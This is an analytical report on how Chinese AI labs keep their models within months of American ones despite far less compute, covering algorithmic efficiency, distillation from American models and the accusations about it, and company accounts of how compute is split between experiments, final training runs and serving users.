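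Small labs can find many algorithmic improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. A developer with no more than eight H100s could have produced half of them. Sanderson and colleagues trained small models with several methods that help at any scale and found that together these cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Both studies suggest that a compute shortage does not stop innovation, but not that it speeds innovation up, because a lab with more chips can run the same small experiments and more of them.

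Small training runs let a lab try new methods while risking less compute. A failed run at V3's scale wastes about a hundredth of the compute of a failed run at Grok 3's scale. But a lab with a tenth of the compute can absorb only a tenth as much waste, so it benefits only if its runs are small relative to its own compute. A lab with more compute can also choose such runs.

### Gains that grow with scale

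Suppose a new method helps large training runs more than small ones. It triples effective compute for a lab that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by six for a lab that trains with 10²⁶. The gap in effective compute then grows from tenfold to twentyfold, even though both labs use the method. If the method tripled effective compute for both, the gap would stay at tenfold.

The transformer is the clearest case of an algorithm that saves more compute at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared it with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the size of notable training runs in 2023, the saving is 352-fold. By the same method, total algorithmic progress over a decade would be about 3,360-fold at that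 size but perhaps only 20-fold for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. For comparison, Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, gives 32-fold over ten years. Since every major lab now uses transformers, each tenfold increase in compute adds more capability than it would with the older networks, which makes a compute lead a bigger advantage than it used to be.

It is less clear whether the techniques in DeepSeek's reports work this way. Sanderson and colleagues class mixture of experts and sparse attention as methods that help mainly at large scale, and they put the strongest gains from mixture of experts above 10²³ FLOP. In their experiments, methods of this class made small models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* instead treats mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving. V3's training run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so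 leading Chinese labs are already past the threshold. It matters more to them whether gains keep growing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither study tested runs near that size.

Published methods also spread to rival labs. DeepSeek described V3's methods in its report and released code for V4's attention, so any American lab can apply them on a larger cluster. The exchange is uneven because the leading American labs publish much less, though American researchers supplied several of the ideas that DeepSeek started from. A published method gives its inventor an advantage only until rivals use it in their next training run, which is more consistent with a few months of unusual efficiency than with a lasting Chinese lead.

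Testing also takes compute. By the six-operations rule, each of DeepSeek's large ablation runs for multi-token prediction took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3's final run. The runs for the three published sets of ablations (multi-token prediction, load balancing and 8-bit training) took roughly a fifth as much compute as the final run, not counting ideas DeepSeek tried and dropped. A lab with ten times the compute could run the same tests using 2% as much compute as a final run ten times as large, or test at ten times the scale. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubles every year, so labs with few chips may find it harder to make the largest discoveries themselves.

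### What small experiments cannot show

Savings from separate ablations do not simply multiply. When *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combined the improvements it had tested one by one, they cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their individual savings gives 21.7. DeepSeek's six techniques probably overlap too, so multiplying their individual savings would exaggerate V3's advantage.

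Results at one model size can also mislead about another, as the general knowledge scores in DeepSeek's ablations show. The 352-fold figure relies on a far longer extrapolation, from experiments between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²³. Epoch's article calls this "heroically extrapolating" and notes that the relationship between gains and scale may itself change with scale. However, the study found that the transformer and the better balance of model size and training text would still explain most of the measured progress if the difference in scaling between the two networks were 25% larger or smaller than estimated. The result also depends on how well the researchers tuned the older network, since tuning can change such comparisons. Developers thought for years that SGD, a simpler training algorithm, was much worse for transformers than Adam, the usual one, until better settings nearly closed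 the gap.

Small experiments rarely expose the failures that threaten large runs. DeepSeek and Meituan both make a point of reporting that their training never had to restart from an earlier saved version, which would have wasted days of work on thousands of chips. Most of these small experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, although by one estimate the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A method that hurts a small model may help a large one, and only a lab with the resources to run large tests would discover this.

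## Experiments on imitation: distillation and the cost of following

A lab that wants to match an existing model can skip much of the original work. It can read the leader's published methods and hire the leader's former employees. The lab also takes less risk in committing compute because it knows the goal is reachable. It can then train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. These savings help explain the small capability gap only if Chinese labs gain more from them than American labs do.

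### How quickly others reproduced o1

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other labs produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute to refine it. The article also reports, secondhand, that Anthropic had a working version within two weeks. These intervals understate how long following takes, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

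DeepSeek's own experiments suggest why the idea was easy to copy once others knew it worked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone, using no worked examples from people or other models. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format. According to the original report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition, to 77.9%.

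R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. An intermediate version trained on those examples solved 59% of the AIME problems, and later training brought the final R1 to 79.8%. Most of R1's mathematical skill therefore seems to have come from reinforcement learning.

Something similar happened in protein science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, but it scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

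### R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The training set had about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives the results as percentages, including those for V3, which has the same base model as R1 but not its reasoning training.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
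|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, taught by R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, taught by R1 | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, taught by R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, taught by R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| V3 (no reasoning training) | 37 billion | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored about 90% as high as R1 on AIME, and even the 7-billion model beat V3 by 16 points there. The gap with R1 grew quickly below 14 billion parameters. The smallest model scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH, where even V3 is near the maximum, but little more than a third as high on AIME. On GPQA, a four-choice science test, it scored only nine points above guessing.

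Training these models on R1's examples took very little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a five-thousandth of what R1 took. This estimate excludes Alibaba's pre-training of Qwen and the inference compute R1 used to write the examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the small models did better after learning from R1 than after the same reinforcement learning applied to them directly.

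How well this carries over to a Chinese lab learning from an American model depends partly on which of the model's outputs the lab can train on. Epoch AI describes the Qwen models as learning from R1's full probabilities for each token, which a customer of a closed model never gets. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes ordinary training on R1's text, which any customer could do. This description fits DeepSeek's account better. But R1 shows its reasoning, while OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning, so an outsider would probably learn less from GPT or Gemini. All of DeepSeek's students were also smaller than their teacher, whereas Moonshot or Z.ai wants a full-sized model that can compete with the teacher.

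### Olmo 3 and the price of synthetic data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) covers a wider range of tests. It compares a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. The institute trained its own model on about a sixth as many tokens, including synthetic examples written by other models. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved, because the developers also made many other improvements.

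Olmo 3's developers claim only to have narrowed the gap with the best open models of its size, though Epoch credits it with outperforming them on multiple benchmarks. In the developers' table, Olmo 3 beats Qwen 3 on 7 of 16 tests, including the 2025 AIME (78.1 to 70.9), and trails on 9, including GPQA (57.5 to 67.3) and a set of programming problems (83.3 to 90.2). The sixfold saving thus came with slightly weaker results than Qwen 3's overall.

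The token count also leaves out the large amount of compute used to generate the synthetic data. Training took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, reports in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team used millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer, plus donated cloud credits, to produce synthetic data. The chips differ, so the hours are not strictly comparable, but generating the data evidently took at least as much compute as training on it. When a Chinese lab uses an American company's model as the teacher, it buys that compute from the American company by the token, so counts of Chinese chips don't include it.

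OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, judging by their speed. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, the same rate at which Arena's voters preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one in March 2026. The mini models do worse on tests of factual recall, though.

### How fast catching up gets cheaper

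*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the compute saved by imitation together with every other saving. It comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. The team took Epoch's estimates of training compute and Artificial Analysis index scores for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), it picked out the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how fast the necessary compute fell.

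On the median line, the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels fell about 60-fold a year. Unlike Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate, these figures include gains from reasoning and distillation. As a check, the team compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which roughly matches the 60-fold rate.

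The individual lines range from twofold a year to 30,000-fold. The method always selects the model with the lowest compute, so a single underestimate can set the trend, and an early version with faulty data gave 200-fold. An inefficient first model can also distort the trend. The 30,000-fold line starts with Grok 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, too soon for the difference to reflect a tenfold gain in training efficiency. The method also makes reasoning models look more compute-efficient because it ignores the extra compute they use to answer each question.

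Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such a spread shows the method is unreliable. He first attributed the high result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but withdrew that claim when the author removed both models and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average. He agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

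If a follower's compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed to reach a known level falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year instead of threefold, the lag formula predicts that a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of five to six months instead of ten. That is close to the measured lag, but it is weak support for any particular explanation. The trend lines behind these rates follow the cheapest model at each level, and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp was among those models in September 2025, so the estimate partly restates the fact that Chinese labs catch up cheaply.

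### Can imitation close a tenfold gap?

MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, and Epoch AI doubts that firms in their position can make up the difference by inventing better methods. Experiments take compute, and the richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

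Epoch also doubts that copying methods is enough to explain the small capability gap, because American labs read Chinese papers too and researchers move both ways between rich and poor labs. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

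This part of the argument is weaker than it looks because the spending on experiments doesn't show how much more the two firms would have needed if nobody had been ahead of them. Knowledge also doesn't flow quite equally in both directions. An American lab can copy DeepSeek's memory compression, but a leader has no one ahead of it from whom to learn which research directions are worth a large investment, as other labs learned from o1. Epoch cites economic research in which a firm's market value rises 2–3% when similar firms raise their research spending by 10%, but concedes that this is not comparable to a saving in compute.

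Distillation, by contrast, helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch guesses from the R1, Olmo 3 and mini-model evidence that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. The lag formula offers a rough test. If frontier effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold gap produces a lag of ten months. A threefold saving would cut that to about five months, and a sixfold saving to about two. The average measured lag of seven months implies only a twofold saving. Distillation may save less compute at the frontier than in the experiments, or the gap in training compute may be wider than tenfold. If it is sixteenfold, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a threefold saving gives a lag of just over seven months.

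### The American accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service to train on Claude's outputs. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, mainly targeting coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic concluded that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction, but it published no measurement of the effect on any Chinese model. Anthropic competes with these firms and supports export controls, and it presents distillation as a reason to keep the controls.

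The American government went further on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and think the Chinese government probably knew. In their summary, they claim that distillation cuts development time and costs, but give no figure for either. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies also credit distillation with narrowing the performance gap. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they dispute the cost DeepSeek reported for V3 because it leaves out the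 true cost of the distilled data.

According to TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba*, the agencies also list Kimi K3 among the student models and Claude Fable 5 among the teachers. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Both claims could be true if Kimi K3 learned from older models on the list.

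Beijing called the accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times, which quotes no reply from the companies themselves. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines also used data from a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to begin refining its own model, Inkling, which is legal because Moonshot publishes K2.5 openly.

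### What the data could be worth

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Olmo 3's main set of refinement examples had 20 billion, so this is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens. Lambert considers the effect on DeepSeek's next model negligible. The Qwen models trained on R1's output used a similar amount, but they were small and learned from R1's full reasoning.

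Reinforcement learning limits how far a teacher model's outputs can take a student model, because it trains the student on its own attempts, and the teacher's attempts are a poor substitute. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and the student has to generate its own. The teacher's examples mainly help the student solve some problems at the start, so that it has successes to learn from.

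*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes the same case and comes from the AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs. It cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can start without a teacher. A lab can also have its model answer each question many times, train it on the correct answers and repeat, which works but wastes compute. American labs pay human experts billions of dollars for worked examples. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but they learn from models because it is cheaper.

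Lambert expects teachers to matter most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Both he and Zyphra build models with synthetic data, so they have some interest in distillation being seen as mild, while Anthropic has an interest in it being seen as severe. Training the same frontier-sized model with and without the teacher's data would settle the dispute, but neither side has published such an experiment.

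### The floor under the lag, and what happens without access

A lab that relies on imitation cannot catch up completely, because it has to wait for the leader to release a model, collect its outputs, train on them and release the result. If a training run takes three months, Epoch's figure, the lag would be at least that long. It could be shorter for a lab that already has a good base model, since Olmo 3's refinement took nine of its 56 days. MiniMax began using Anthropic's new model within a day. Chinese models were never less than four months behind between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with a minimum lag but could have other causes.

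Student models sometimes surpass their teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, and Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could use unreleased versions of Opus, while a foreign rival has to wait for the public release.

If Chinese labs lost access to American models, the lag formula predicts a one-time increase. Where distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by d, and the frontier grows by a factor g each year, losing it adds

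log d / log g

years to the lag. With g at 15, a twofold saving is worth about three months and a fourfold saving about six. The lag would then stay at its new level as long as the compute ratio did.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models' outputs would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, with independent labs hurt more than large technology companies that have their own data. This holds only if Chinese labs can replace those outputs with human experts or open models at little extra cost. Lambert doubts that anyone could cut off access completely and thinks limits on chip sales would do more. Epoch AI notes that American labs could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Followers would then start learning from each model later, but the American labs would lose some of the sales that help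 pay for the next one.

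## Company accounts: how labs divide compute between experiments, final runs and users

A lab that is short of chips can protect the size of its final training run by using less compute for experiments and for serving users. If Chinese labs do this, the US–China gap in final training runs is smaller than the gap in total compute, and Chinese models should score closer to American ones than the gap in total compute would suggest. Figures published by companies or obtained by journalists allow a partial check.

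### DeepSeek's six million dollars

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 puts the final training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. That is the price of renting its 2,048 H800 chips for 57 days. It excludes the price of buying the cluster, staff pay and, as DeepSeek states, all earlier research and ablation experiments.

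When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek added that R1 had taken 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero, 41,000 to R1 itself and 5,000 to preparing training examples. The total excludes V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

It is fairer to compare the $6 million figure for V3 with the cost of one American final run than with a firm's annual spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values of 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.10 give about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million, or 70 times the V3 figure. Commentators often quoted the $6 million as the cost of developing V3 and compared it with the billions that American firms spend in a year. OpenAI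 spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, roughly 900 times the V3 figure, but that money paid for a year of experiments and several models.

### Experiments take most of the research budget

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how MiniMax, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and OpenAI divided their research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their compute bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's bill is fairly easy to interpret because the company owns no training clusters and rents what it needs, an approach its prospectus calls "light-asset", according to ChinaTalk. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and reporters later described.

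No company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu started from estimates of each released model's training FLOP and converted them into chip time:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, which they put at 15% to 35% for pre-training. They then multiplied the chip-hours by a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. The formula can be checked against V3 because DeepSeek published its chip-hours. Training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.8 million hours on chips that peak at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. This implies a utilisation of about 20%, which is within the assumed range.

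| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 – June 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Final runs in dollars | About $480 million | About $27 million | About $32 million |

Experiments here include everything outside the final runs, such as generating synthetic data and training models the company never released. DeepSeek has not published its total spending on R&D compute. If V3's $5.6 million final run took a similar share, that total would be between $25 million and $58 million.

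Each percentage is uncertain. The OpenAI documents listed $3 billion of training compute, plus $1 billion of research compute written off over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. If it was three years, total R&D compute was $6 billion and the final runs took 8%. Z.ai's bill covers only the compute it bought from others, so including its own machines would lower its 12.3%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes MiniMax's video research. The total itself may also be too low, because another Epoch AI table gives almost the same sum, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that is the right period, the twelve-month bill was larger and MiniMax's share is below 22.6%.

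These are also shares of spending, and each dollar spent on final runs buys more computation. Chips can sit idle while researchers debug, restart and wait between experiments, but developers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. If utilisation were 30% in final runs and 15% elsewhere, final runs that took 10% of spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

The split limits how much compute imitation could save. A follower that knew in advance which methods would work, and could skip every experiment, would need about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget to repeat its final runs. That roughly tenfold saving is about the size of the whole compute gap. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore devote a larger share of compute to final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this pattern, and it is also the company that Anthropic accused of the most extensive distillation.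 Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

### How much goes to users

The same kind of accounts show how much compute each company used to serve customers.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
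| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4–3.0 billion | 27–34% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figures for Anthropic in 2025 come from press reports of its projections, and those for 2026 from the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated the R&D figure by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free users from a total of $8.95 billion. That R&D figure includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the rest of its R&D compute between experiments and final runs. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and users, according to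 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The two American companies used 25% to 50% of their compute to serve users, and the two Chinese companies used 5% to 20%. Combined with the final-run shares, these figures imply that final runs took roughly 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, compared with about 12% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax. The Chinese companies' shares were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. That difference would account for the factor of about two that scaling theory leaves unexplained, given a tenfold compute gap and a seven-month lag. This is weak evidence, though, because the comparison relies on one American company in one year, and MiniMax's figure could be off by half.

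American labs do not seem to be depriving their research of compute to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of its compute serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27%. It told investors that demand for its models had consistently exceeded its supply of compute. It was therefore leaving some customers unserved while it put about two-thirds of its compute into research and internal use. Its spending has since risen faster still. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, with more than half of that in the third quarter. Some of the increase came from higher prices, since Anthropic paid $5 billion for short-term capacity, which costs more per chip.

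Large Chinese technology companies probably divide their compute differently from MiniMax and Z.ai. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that daily demand took up "the vast majority of our compute", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Alibaba runs a cloud business and serves far more people than a start-up. Z.ai installs models on customers' premises, so the compute that runs those models would not appear in its accounts.

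Chinese labs can save their Nvidia chips for training by serving users on Huawei's. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that these chips are enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. Chinese labs can also run small experiments on chips from several domestic makers, though nobody has shown that a mix of chips works for a single large training run.

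### The size of final runs

Estimates of individual final runs are easier to find than accounts, but they differ a good deal in quality.

| Model | Release | Final run (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI's estimate, from DeepSeek's disclosures |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Cunningham, from Meituan's disclosures |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Cunningham, with an assumed amount of text |
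| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.8–3.5 × 10²⁶ | Calculated from Epoch AI's cluster estimate, at 25% utilisation |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |

Moonshot has disclosed that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, but not how much text it used to train the model. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for LongCat 2.0. The six-operations rule then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to his published figure. Twice as much text would double the size of the run, but it would still be well under 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. Cunningham thinks such a run may use a fifth or less of a development programme's total compute, which is in line with the shares at MiniMax and Z.ai.

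American labs have not disclosed the training compute of their 2026 models, so K3 can only be compared with American runs from a year earlier. It used a bit more than a third as much compute as GPT-5 and about a twentieth as much as Grok 4. The ratio for models of the same date depends on how much American runs have grown since. If OpenAI's main models kept growing at 1.6-fold a year, the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, its run in mid-2026 took about 10²⁶ FLOP, some four times K3's. If the largest American run grew fivefold from Grok 4, it was about a hundred times K3's. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the lag formula gives lags of seven months for the first ratio and 21 months for the second. Measured lags are closer to seven months, but they don't establish the size of the American runs, because a large run may also be inefficient.

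The size of the final run has also become a worse guide to a lab's total effort. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, GPT-5's final run would have cost about $150 million, less than 2% of the projected R&D compute spending for 2025.

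### Two invented labs

A made-up example shows how this can hide a compute gap. One lab has 100,000 H100e. It uses half to serve users and 10,000 for its final run, which leaves 40,000 for experiments, enough to run 40 tests of 1,000 chips each at once. Another lab has 10,000 H100e. It also uses half to serve users but puts 4,000 into its final run, which leaves enough for one test of 1,000 chips.

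The large lab has 10 times as much total compute as the small one, and uses 2.5 times as much for its final run and 40 times as much for experiments. If each test takes two weeks, the large lab can complete 1,040 in a year and the small one 26. Benchmarks test the model produced by the final run. By the lag formula, a 2.5-fold difference in compute for that run corresponds to a lag of about four months, compared with ten months for the full tenfold gap.

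The small lab in the example gets its good score by doing less research, which is possible only if someone else has already found out what works. If it had copied the large lab's proportions, it would have put 1,000 chips into the final run and had room for four tests. It spends 80% of its research compute on the final run, far more than the real Chinese start-ups Z.ai (12%) and MiniMax (about 23%). Its size is realistic, since MiniMax's research bill would be enough to rent roughly 8,000 to 11,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

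Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute available to all Chinese developers a few months later. OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled in each of the two preceding years.

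### What more experiments buy

A lab that runs more experiments should find better methods more often. If one test in 20 turns up a useful improvement, the large invented lab has an 87% chance of at least one success in each round, and the small lab has a 5% chance. Better judgement about what to test would help the small lab, but even if one in five of its tests succeeded, it would average 0.2 successes per round against the large lab's two.

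This overstates the advantage in two ways. Labs test their most promising ideas first, so the fortieth test is probably worth less than the first. Many useful tests also need far fewer than 1,000 chips. The small lab could use its spare 1,000 chips to run 125 eight-chip tests at once, and eight chips were enough for half of the innovations Barnett studied. The number of experiments it can run therefore limits a small lab mainly in work that needs large tests, such as checking whether a method still helps at the scale of a frontier run.

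The behaviour of the richest labs suggests that they value running many experiments. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research as on its final runs, and Anthropic kept most of its compute for research while customers were waiting. They could be misjudging the returns, and investors' money may make them less careful. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, but concedes that those ideas may not have needed much compute. Rich labs also pay more and attract strong researchers, so their record doesn't show how much of their success came from chips and how much from people.

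SpaceXAI is the closest real case to the small invented lab, with a very large final run and less compute for other work. At the end of 2025 it had about a third of OpenAI's compute, yet it had given Grok 4 a far larger final run than OpenAI gave the stronger GPT-5. This supports the view that research before the final run is worth more than making that run larger. However, the training figures are speculative, and OpenAI may simply have had better researchers.

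The case that good research judgement helps make up for less compute rests partly on DeepSeek. Epoch's article counts DeepSeek's memory compression and its reinforcement learning without a critic as signs of great research taste. It suggests that rich labs may prefer proven methods because they lose more when a large run fails, but it still predicts that they will find improvements faster overall. Comparisons between American labs provide little evidence about judgement because their compute is too similar. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and its Claude Opus 5.5 was a point ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026. By the lag formula, a compute gap of that size is worth less than two months, which a well-timed release can hide.

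Compute may matter more if AI systems take over more of the research, because a lab needs chips to run its AI researchers as well as their experiments. In April 2026 Epoch's author described the gains from using AI for research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

### What Chinese researchers report

Leading Chinese researchers disagree about what limits them most. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute and put massive amounts into next-generation research, while Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". If he is right about Alibaba, the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. For example, if a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American rival's chips and uses a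 fifth of them for research, while the rival uses half, the rival has 25 times as much research compute. Lin had a reason to stress the shortage, since it helps explain why Qwen trailed, but he also knew how his team used its chips.

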